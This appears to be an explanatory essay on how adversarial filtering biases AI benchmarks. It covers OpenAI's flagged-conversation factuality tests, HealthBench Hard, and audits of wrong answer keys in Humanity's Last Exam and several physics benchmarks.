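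OpenAI does not say that it reran GPT-5.4, but it almost certainly did. The conversations came from several earlier models, so the flagged replies could not have been used as GPT-5.4's results. OpenAI also compares how many claims the two models make per response, which required GPT-5.4's own replies. In a general note in the card, it explains that comparison values come from the latest versions of older models. So the 3% is not the difference between a new model's failure rate and a recorded failure rate of 100%.

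Taken literally, "23% more likely to be factually correct" would mean that GPT-5.4 got at least 19% of its claims wrong. If it had got 90% right, a 23% increase would put GPT-5.5 above 100%. OpenAI probably meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false. It used that wording for the previous comparison on flagged prompts, reporting in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's and its responses were 18% less likely to contain an error.

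The 3% is also a relative change. If 60% of GPT-5.4's responses contained an error, the figure for GPT-5.5 would be about 58%.

GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response, and the arithmetic supports this. If GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per response, 5% of them were false and errors were independent, 64% of its responses would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95^20). A 23% reduction would make 3.85% of GPT-5.5's claims false. At about 25 claims per response, 62% of its responses would then contain an error, which is 3% lower than for GPT-5.4.

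In this example, the average response contains almost as many false claims as before (0.96, down from 1.00) and five more true ones. That may well be a better answer, but a model can also lower its error rate per claim by adding safe, obvious statements.

The choice of conversations also favours the newer model. The commentator thezvi made this point in *GPT 5.5* when the card came out. He wrote that testing on existing failures should in theory give any new model a small edge, and he was not sure that the result reflected a general improvement. Even a small edge can matter. In the invented example above, an equally good model that shared nine tenths of its predecessor's weak points appeared to make 9% fewer errors, three times the reduction that OpenAI found for responses.

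How much of this applies to GPT-5.5 depends on which models made the errors that users flagged. If most of the conversations came from GPT-5.4, the bias could account for the whole 3%. If most came from much older models, neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.5 was the filter model, and the comparison is fairer. OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models", so the 3% is weak evidence of any improvement. The 23% is better evidence, but only about claims in conversations like these. Users flag only the errors they notice (and are sometimes wrong about those), so the test is unlikely to include false statements that nobody would question.

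OpenAI has kept using the test and, with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, began reporting both whether a response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the specific error the user had flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

Selection alone could produce this pattern, because a flagged error is a specific mistake by one model, and another model can be just as unreliable while making different mistakes. Targeted repairs could also produce it, which would put OpenAI close to the "debugger's nightmare" of Frankl and colleagues. The more informative measure counts any error, and Sol improved only slightly on it.

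A comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) suggests that the bias is not always large. It sets the flagged conversations beside two other sets of prompts, one representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and one made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For all three sets, a language model with web access checks the replies for errors, and OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. OpenAI says that none of the results reflect how common errors are in production.

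The fact-heavy set works as a control because OpenAI chose it by type of request, not by recorded failure. If selection explained much of a new model's gain, its error rate should fall further on the flagged conversations than on the fact-heavy ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), a card for updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and the smaller Luna, compared both with GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three sets. Luna's were roughly 30% lower on the flagged and fact-heavy sets and over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions.

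Neither model looked noticeably better on the flagged conversations than on the fact-heavy ones. The percentages are rounded, which could hide a difference of a few points, but a 60% reduction on prompts that nobody had picked for failure is hard to attribute to selection. Many of the flags may date from models older than all of those compared, or OpenAI's models may tend to get the same things wrong.

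In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the flagged conversations and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged errors. The improvement was largest at the lowest reasoning settings, where the model spends the least time thinking before it answers. The card has no fact-heavy set to serve as a control. OpenAI warns more plainly than in earlier cards that it expects the error rates on this test to be much higher than the true rates in production.

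Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, and then the original figures again. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the original figures and 79% lower in the temporary ones. Forlini does not identify the test behind these numbers, so they may not come from the flagged conversations.

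OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is as large as Astra's whole rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, objected that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" for OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of a difference between two models is due to chance.

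### HealthBench Hard, where the share is known

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers about health, shows the effect of selection clearly because OpenAI reports scores for both the full benchmark and a hard subset. The full benchmark has 5,000 realistic health conversations. A grader scores each reply against criteria written for that conversation, so the result is the share of available points earned, not the share of replies that pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the subset, HealthBench Hard, as 1,000 especially difficult cases that most models still failed when it was released.

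GPT-5.5 scores 56.5 on HealthBench and 31.5 on HealthBench Hard. The model and the subject are the same, so the 25-point difference comes from the choice of conversations. Both scores include a correction for length, because longer replies tend to satisfy more criteria. The correction lowers the scores of replies longer than 2,000 characters and raises the scores of shorter ones.

The formula for failure rates also works for average scores. Here the selected set is 1,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or 20%. The length correction differs between the two sets, so the calculation should use the uncorrected scores, 58.4 for the full benchmark and 33.8 for the selected set. If every conversation counts equally, GPT-5.5 must average about 64.6 on the other 4,000, since 0.2 × 33.8 + 0.8 × 64.6 is about 58.4. This weighting recovers GPT-5.5's average on HealthBench as a whole, but not on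 the health questions people actually ask ChatGPT, because the 20% is a share of the benchmark and not of ordinary use.

The subset is even more misleading for weaker models. The table shows OpenAI's published scores for some of its earlier models, without the length correction. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Other 4,000 conversations |
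|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 66.9 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 58.3 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |

On the hard subset alone, GPT-4o appears unable to answer health questions, but it earned about 40% of the points on everything else. The subset is useful for comparing these four models because it keeps them in the same order and spreads them a little further apart, but its scores understate how well they perform overall.

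If some of these four models were among those whose failures defined the subset, their scores on it are also biased downwards, which gives later models an advantage. Any such advantage has not helped newer models much. With the length correction, GPT-5 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard and Astra scored 36.6. Without it, GPT-5 scored 41.6 and Astra 34.2, while the average reply shrank from 2,880 characters to 1,697. Whether OpenAI's models have improved on these conversations since GPT-5 therefore depends on how much the scoring rewards short replies.

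The latest step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, shows how a hard subset can exaggerate a general improvement. The uncorrected score on HealthBench Hard rose by 3.1 points, from 31.1 to 34.2, while the score on the full benchmark rose by 1.3 points. The gain on the other 4,000 conversations works out to about 0.9 points. Nearly half of the overall gain came from the hardest fifth of the benchmark, and a reader who saw only that fifth would overestimate Astra's improvement on the rest by a factor of more than three.

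## Faulty questions and wrong answer keys among the selected items

If a question's answer key (the reference answer used for marking) is wrong, a correct reply counts as a failure. Most benchmarks contain a few wrong keys. Adversarial filtering concentrates them because it keeps nearly every question with a wrong key but removes most sound questions.

Suppose a benchmark maker starts with 10,000 candidate questions, 300 of which have a wrong answer key, and keeps only the questions that a filter model fails. If the model fails every question with a wrong key and 10% of the sound ones, the benchmark keeps all 300 faulty questions and 970 of the 9,700 sound ones. The faulty share rises from 3% to 24% (300 out of 1,270). With a stronger filter model that fails only 1% of the sound questions, 97 of them remain and the faulty share is 76%.

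In general, if a share *e* of the candidates has a wrong key and the model fails on a share *f* of the sound ones, then:

faulty share among the failures = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

| Candidates with a wrong key (*e*) | *f* = 50% | *f* = 10% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 3% | 6% | 24% | 76% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

A better filter model makes the problem worse because it lowers *f* without changing *e*. Adding more filter models also lowers *f*, which is then the share of sound questions that all of them fail. If 24% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 76%. A reader who takes that score at face value will underrate the model, which can matter for safety as well as science.

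The assumption that a wrong key always produces a failure is a little too strong. A model may make the same mistake as the question writer, guess the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, or have seen the key in training. If it fails on only 80% of the faulty questions, the 24% in the example becomes 20%. Human checks after filtering also help, but reviewers who catch half of the faulty questions lower the 24% to 13% and the 76% only to 61%.

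The denominator is the share of all candidates that pass the filter. For Humanity's Last Exam, that was about 19% of attempts. So if only one attempt in twenty had a wrong key, about 27% of the submissions that reached the reviewers would have had a wrong key. The option to revise and retry makes this worse, since a contributor with a wrong key has no need to retry.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests built from real conversations, where a grader's verdict replaces the answer key. If a model misbehaves in one turn in 2,000, and the grader also wrongly flags one turn in 2,000, half of the collected "failures" are harmless replies. A person therefore has to confirm each collected failure before it goes into the test.

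### What annotators made of the items that filters keep

Early evidence of this problem came in 2019 from Adversarial NLI, where checkers confirmed the writer's label for only about half of the apparent model errors. In 2021, Phang and colleagues tested whether stronger filter models worsen the problem. They used SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI, because five crowd workers had labelled each validation item in both. The datasets' makers had kept an item if at least three of the five agreed, and used the majority label as the answer key.

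Phang and colleagues filtered the validation items with each of 18 models and measured how much the crowd workers had agreed on the items that remained. Agreement was almost always lower when the filter model was stronger. The items that AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement whichever model was used. The number of remaining items does not explain the lower agreement with stronger models, because on these two datasets that number did not fall steadily as model strength increased.

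Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues leave open whether the items were mislabelled, ambiguous, or difficult enough that careless workers got them wrong. But when the vote was three to two, the key could have been different if one worker had been more careful, and a benchmark made of such items compares models on the labels that people agreed on least. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these items and scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of human answers.

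The models in that experiment are tiny by current standards. The concern has grown since then because today's models fail on far fewer sound questions.

### Old benchmarks, where most remaining failures were not failures

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well. They gave each question to several of the leading models as of January 2025 and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken. One arithmetic problem, for example, mentions ten cattle stalls and then twenty.

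The table gives five of the fifteen. The error counts are averages over all the models tested.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Faulty | Errors per model before | Errors per model after | Errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 30 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 75% |
| HotpotQA (reading comprehension) | 250 | 72 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
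| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 200 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0% |

A "hard" version of SVAMP made from an average model's failures would have contained mostly broken questions. The mathematics questions from MMLU would have been safe to filter this way, because few were faulty and the models still made many real mistakes on them. The logic questions had no faults, probably because a program generated them.

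Models failed only about half of SVAMP's 30 faulty questions, whereas the formula assumes they fail all of them. They often got the others right by guessing what the writer had meant. Had they failed all 30, faults would have caused 87% of the errors instead of 77%. The formula therefore somewhat overstates the share of errors caused by faults when those faults are ambiguities rather than plainly wrong keys.

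Vendrow and colleagues point out that their counts are lower bounds, since a faulty question escaped inspection if every model gave the answer in the key. They also found that almost every model still failed on some simple questions after the cleaning. Before the cleaning, nobody could tell these real mistakes from errors caused by faulty questions or wrong answer keys.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

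Humanity's Last Exam combined a strict filter with a light check of the answers. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own AI research agent and independent experts to compare the answers to the 321 text-only questions with the published literature. The literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29%.

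An AI agent can misread a paper, and papers can be wrong too, so 30% may be too high. Phan and colleagues' own experts disagreed with a smaller share of the answers, 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Even those rates are several times the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, which had a looser filter and a stricter check.

The largest audit covers all 2,500 public questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had outside experts judge each question, answer and worked solution. They also ran several models eight times on each question to see whether the answer could be reproduced, and their own experts then made the decision. Questions that seemed repairable went to two independent teams for correction and back to the in-house experts. The audit sorted the questions into three groups:

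- 668 were sound as they stood.
- 1,143 needed a correction and received one.
- 689 remained uncertain, because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

The 73% figure overstates how much of the exam was faulty, because some of the 1,143 corrections changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, and many of the uncertain questions may be fine. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on the questions whose text or answer had changed, and 10 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%, on the whole text-only exam. If the entire gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the exam (9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation also gives 26% for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

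Roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that affected scoring, not counting any among the uncertain ones. One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that computer chips introduce small rounding differences, but the question was about the theory, in which the rate is exactly 1.

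After correction, the changed questions were easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on them and about 40% on the others. One would expect this if many had passed the filter only because their answer keys were wrong. Questions with wrong keys could pass at any difficulty, whereas sound questions had to be hard enough that every filter model got them wrong.

Two other explanations are possible. The unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, and any wrong keys among these lower the score. Zhai and colleagues also let models propose corrections, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops one of the model families tested. A team with no model of its own would be a better judge. However, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, no more than its competitors did.

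Models had also been very confident in the answers that the old keys counted as wrong. Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 on the changed questions. This suggests that reviewers could easily find possible errors by looking for questions on which several models confidently give the same "wrong" answer. A good trick question produces that pattern too, so an expert still has to decide whether each question has an error.

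The makers of Humanity's Last Exam have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam as a legacy test. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, because cutting the exam from 2,500 questions to 1,000 changed the mix of questions as well as the number of faults.

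One round of cleaning may not be enough. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects, was a cleaned version of an earlier benchmark. In 2026 OpenAI published another audit of it, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

### The Yale physics audit

Physicists were reporting that AI models helped them a great deal with their work, yet the models scored badly on physics benchmarks. To investigate this discrepancy, a group led by physicists and computer scientists at Yale audited six benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026). They ran leading models on the benchmarks and asked physicists to find out why the models' answers had been marked wrong.

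Reviewers placed each case in one of three categories. A benchmark error meant that the question or its key was faulty. A grader error meant that the question and key were sound, but the marking program had rejected a correct answer. The remaining cases counted as model errors.

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
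| HLE-Physics | Experts | 98 rejected, out of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | Exercises up to Olympiad level | 56 rejected, out of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Existing exercises | 74 rejected, out of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate exercises | 22 rejected, out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Experts | All 50 | 30 | Not known | 2 |
| CritPt | Experts | 56 out of 70, chosen by the reviewers' expertise | 21 | Not known | 5 |

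HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, is the only one of the six known to have been adversarially filtered. Ansari and colleagues describe where the other five got their questions but do not report whether their makers filtered the questions against models.

For the first four benchmarks in the table, reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. On HLE-Physics, the model had up to five attempts at each question, with tools such as code execution on the fifth, and a question went to review only if the marking program rejected every attempt. The model also had up to five attempts on PHYBench, but without tools, and had one attempt at each question on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics.

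Some of the faults are easy to see. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where the two angles lie between pairs of stars. The answer key had −√2, but neither part of the fraction can be negative. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2. Some grader errors were just as obvious. On one PHYBench question, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18, but the grading program awarded no points.

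UGPhysics shows that a strong filter model can select mostly faulty questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong on 22 of the 100 sampled questions after a single attempt. A benchmark made from those 22 would contain 18 faulty questions, three on which the grader wrongly rejected the model's answer, and one that the model got wrong. None of the failures on PRISM-Physics were real model errors. In the formula, *e* should therefore include grader errors as well as wrong keys, because a filter keeps questions affected by either.

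Filtering is not the only cause of faults, because very hard questions are difficult to write and check even without it. Reviewers found faults in 60% of CMT-Benchmark questions and 38% of the CritPt questions they examined, compared with at least 43% of HLE-Physics questions. What counted as a fault also differed between benchmarks. Many of the faults in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt were missing assumptions. For example, one CritPt question did not specify which of two common spin conventions to use, although the choice changes the energy by a factor of four.

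### How much the correction proves

After the audit, the researchers removed the 86 faulty questions from HLE-Physics and ran GPT-5.6 Sol again on the other 116. Its score, averaged over four attempts at each question, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Removing the 86 questions was bound to raise the model's score because it had failed all of them in the run used to choose questions for review, so that rise alone is not evidence that the questions were faulty. The model's 47.3% score was equivalent to 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If none of those were among the 86, its score on the other 116 would be 82% (95.5 / 116), with no correction to any answer key. Removing 86 of the 98 rejected questions at random would have produced almost the same improvement.

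The model had also passed 104 of the 116 remaining questions (90%) in the earlier run, so the "corrected" benchmark favored questions it could already answer, which is the reverse of adversarial filtering. The model's actual score of 78.7% is lower than 82% partly because its answers vary from run to run.

Ansari and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that in many cases the model solved the problem correctly and only the key was wrong, so that "the excluded items are not simply questions the model fails." The star question is an example. If such cases were common, removing the questions took away right answers as well as wrong ones, and the corrected score may be fair. But the labels don't show how common they were, because the reviewers gave each case a single label and counted a faulty question as a benchmark error whether or not the model's answer was right.

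The possible range is wide. Suppose the experts had repaired the 86 questions and put them back, and the model's results on the other 116 stayed the same. Its score on all 202 would be:

- 45% if it solved none of the repaired questions
- 66% if it solved half of them
- 88% if it solved all of them

The 78.7% is correct for the whole set only if the model would solve repaired questions as often as it solved the others. The first case is hard to believe. In HLE-Verified, models did at least as well on the corrected questions as on the whole exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% on CMT-Benchmark after experts had repaired more than half of it. The true figure could plausibly be between 66% and 88%, still far above 47.3%.

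The other models provide a partial check, because nobody used their failures to choose questions for review. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 47.0% to 75.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 41.0% to 64.9%. If their performance on the 116 remaining questions was the same before and after, they matched the key on only about 8% or 9% of the 86 that were removed. Wrong keys would produce this pattern, but so would questions that are too hard for all current models, so the case that the removed questions were faulty must depend mainly on the physicists' judgement.

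That judgement was less certain than the totals suggest. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 rejected HLE-Physics questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third review settled every disagreement. Even if the model was at fault in all 13, at least 73 questions, or 36% of HLE-Physics, would still contain benchmark errors. The reviewers were doctoral students who saw the answer key, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. That preliminary review may have influenced both of them in the same direction.

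### Checking the answers that were marked right

Reviewing only the questions a model failed misses the mistakes that raised its score. A model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the question's writer, or it can guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. A marking program can also accept a wrong answer. Nobody reviewed the 104 HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol passed, so any such mistakes still count in its favour.

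Suppose a model passes 100 of 200 questions, and 30 of the passes and 30 of the failures are on faulty questions. If reviewers check only the failures and remove the 30 faulty questions they find, the model's score rises from 50% to 59% (100 out of 170). If they also check the passes and remove all 60 faulty questions, the score stays at 50% (70 out of 140), which is the model's score on sound questions.

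In a two-sided audit, expert reviewers choose questions without regard to whether the model passed them. If they can't review everything, they can check all the failures and a random sample of the passes, then use the sample to estimate the number of faults among all the passes. Finding four faults in a random 40 of the 104 passes, for example, would suggest about ten among the 104. Ideally, the reviewers work out their own answer first, then see the key and the model's answer without knowing which is which. They repair faulty questions where they can, so that fewer are dropped, and the models then answer the whole repaired set again.

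The Yale group came close to this on CMT-Benchmark. Experts in condensed matter theory reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Removing one question could have added little more than a percentage point, so the rest of the gain came from the repairs, apart from ordinary variation between runs. This rise is therefore better evidence than the larger one on HLE-Physics. But only one expert was assigned to each question, and adding an assumption to a problem can make it easier as well as clearer.

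On CritPt, the model's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, but the repairs explain little of the increase, because the model had already scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions in their original wording. Leaving out the other 14 questions can't explain the rest either. Even if the model had failed all 14, its score on the 56 would have been only 40% under the official marking.

Most of the rise must therefore come from the keys or the marking. CritPt's official solutions are secret, so the physicists worked out their own and checked the model's answers against them. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. Either the official marking rejects many correct answers or the new keys accept some wrong ones, and outsiders can't tell which without the official solutions. A separate audit by Anthropic makes the first explanation more likely. Ansari and colleagues report that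 Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and that its model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

Artificial Analysis now uses a second version, CritPt v2, and counts only a hard subset of 40 of its 70 problems, which is another round of filtering. If three of the 70 problems were still faulty and all three entered the subset because models kept failing them, the faulty share would rise from 4% to 7.5%. Whoever selects a hard subset needs to check the answers again afterward.

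## How the choice of filter model affects rankings and coverage

Filtering the same questions with two different models produces two different benchmarks. Most benchmark makers use only one filter model, so they don't learn which questions another would have kept. In 2021, Phang and colleagues tried 18 filter models.

### Eighteen filter models

Phang and colleagues used AFLite to filter the validation items of two sentence-pair datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used each of the 18 language models in turn as the filter model. They then trained all 18 models on the full training data and tested each one on every filtered set. They used separate copies of the models for filtering and testing, and averaged over repeated runs to reduce the effect of chance.

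On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the items left by the strongest filter model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Stronger filters lowered scores on all four datasets, except that the weakest models scored slightly better on three of them. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple clues, and that a weak filter keeps the items on which those clues mislead. A strong filter answers those items correctly and so removes them.

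The models' ranking also depended on the filter. On SNLI and MNLI, strong filters scrambled the ranking. On the two common-sense datasets, scores fell less and better models still tended to rank above worse ones, though the exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues suggest that this instability may mean adversarially filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models, or that a strong filter leaves mostly items that are hard for every model, so scores cluster near chance and small random differences determine the order. On SNLI and MNLI, nearly all the scores ended up between 35% and 45%. If 18 models were spread evenly over those ten points, neighbouring scores would be about 0.6 points apart. On a set of 1,000 items, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of two neighbours would be little better than random.

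The second reading probably explains much of the change in rankings, but it can't explain the results for tested models that shared a base (the same pretrained network, before any training on the task) with the filter model. These models usually fell several places and never rose, whereas chance would move a model in the middle of the table up about as often as down. The selection itself must have caused the drops, because the items that remain after filtering are the ones that base handles poorly.

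The same penalty appeared when people wrote the items. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, where the filter models were versions of RoBERTa, most models scored about as well as guessing, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues had only two filter models to examine here and draw no firm conclusion, but they advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the model that filtered it. Four of the six filter models for Humanity's Last Exam came from OpenAI, so any such penalty fell mostly on OpenAI's models of that time.

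Results from newer models are more reassuring when the models' scores are far apart. Four OpenAI models ranked in the same order on HealthBench Hard as on the full benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also kept their order on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam after the Yale group removed the faulty ones. Neither comparison changed the filter model, and each included only three or four models. A filtered benchmark can probably distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but a gap of a point or two between leading models is poor evidence that one is better, particularly if one of them is closely related to the filter model.

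### Skills that disappear from the test

Bowman and Dahl also object that adversarial filtering reduces a benchmark's coverage, which is the extent to which it includes all the kinds of request and failure that matter. A benchmark should test every skill its task needs, but a filter removes the items that need only skills the filter model already has. Those skills may be essential, and another model may lack them.

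Suppose a railway company wants to test an assistant that answers passengers' questions. It collects 1,000 questions in the proportions passengers ask them and keeps only those a filter model gets wrong. It then compares two other models, X and Y. Within each skill, whether X or Y fails a question is unrelated to whether the filter model fails it.

| Skill | Candidates | Filter model's failure rate | Selected items | X's failure rate | Y's failure rate |
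|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a departure | 600 | 1% | 6 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Working out a journey time | 300 | 10% | 30 | 5% | 8% |
| Applying notes about holidays and engineering works | 100 | 60% | 60 | 30% | 50% |

Lookups make up 60% of passengers' questions but only 6% of the benchmark. X gets one lookup in ten wrong, which passengers would soon notice, but the benchmark has only six lookups, so X's expected number of failures on them is 0.6. X fails 10.5% of all 1,000 questions and Y fails 7.7%, but on the benchmark X fails 21% and Y fails 34%. The benchmark therefore ranks X above Y, even though X is worse overall and neither model was the filter. If the company had filtered with X instead, 57% of the selected items would have been lookups.

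Bowman and Dahl worry that adversarial filtering rewards models for "being different without being better". A new model can rank above the filter model while making just as many mistakes overall, provided they are different mistakes, because filtering removes the items that the new model gets wrong and the filter model gets right. A developer could do this on purpose by training a new model only on text that was not in the filter model's training data.

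In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) trained small image classifiers on ordinary pictures and on altered sets in which hard pictures replaced the easiest ones. Tested on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a simple network scored 43% after ordinary training and 24% after training on the altered set. A better network lost less than two percentage points. In nearly every experiment, networks trained without the easiest pictures became noticeably worse at recognising them, which a test made only of hard pictures would not have shown.

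### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of easy questions that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made of one original question and three close variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. Kelly and colleagues call the share of families a model gets credit for the reliability floor, and compare it with the share the model can solve when it needs to succeed only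 once in four attempts.

Twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic solved between 98.5% and 100% of families on the lenient measure, but between 18.6% and 92.4% on the strict one, which requires every answer on a family to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the best of the 18 models tested, with 97.8% of questions answered correctly on a single attempt and a strict score of 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strict measure and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Nearly all of these models can do nearly all of the tasks, so most of their failures are on tasks they are able to do.

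If Astra's errors were independent, then at 97.8% accuracy it would get all 16 answers right on only 70% of families (0.978^16). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in a few families. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would indeed fail just over half of all 23-step tasks. If errors cluster, it would fail some kinds of task often and others almost never.

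A benchmark maker who gave Astra one try at each question and kept only the ones it got wrong would discard almost 98% of this exam. The discarded questions would include many that Astra sometimes gets wrong, and a user who asks such questions every day will see those errors.

Yet Humanity's First Exam also went through a filter. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of similar kinds. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models (two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5) got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter is very loose, because a question would pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20) even if every model had only an independent 5% chance of error on each attempt. Questions also had to be easy to explain, need no expertise, and make a failure look absurd.

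These choices make the exam good at finding embarrassing mistakes, but its scores don't estimate reliability on easy requests in general. The exam also emphasizes images, which appear in 58% of the families. Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, account for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text might have a very different experience.

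Coverage also narrowed after filtering. Kelly and colleagues' 321 original questions covered all 23 skills they set out to test, but the finished exam covers only 20. Analogical reasoning is one of the skills with no questions left.

### How a filtered benchmark ages

A filter fits the models of its day. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) give a simple formula for how well an item separates leading models:

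d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how familiar developers or models have become with the item, for instance because it appeared in training data. The function φ is highest at zero and falls on both sides, so an item separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. They all pass an item that is much easier and fail one that is much harder. The formula is an assumption about the shape of the relationship and is not based on measured values, but it describes the history of Humanity's Last Exam well.

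OpenAI's o1 scored about 8% on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the low initial scores to how the exam's makers selected the questions. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reported that even the most advanced models failed 90% of the tasks, but this failure rate was largely a consequence of the filter.

Scale AI's *Frontier Leaderboards* (2025) shows how little the exam separated models at that stage. On 10 April 2025, one model led a preview version with 18.8%, and the next had 9.2%. Six models with scores between 4.0% and 4.7% shared ninth place because their differences were within the margin of error.

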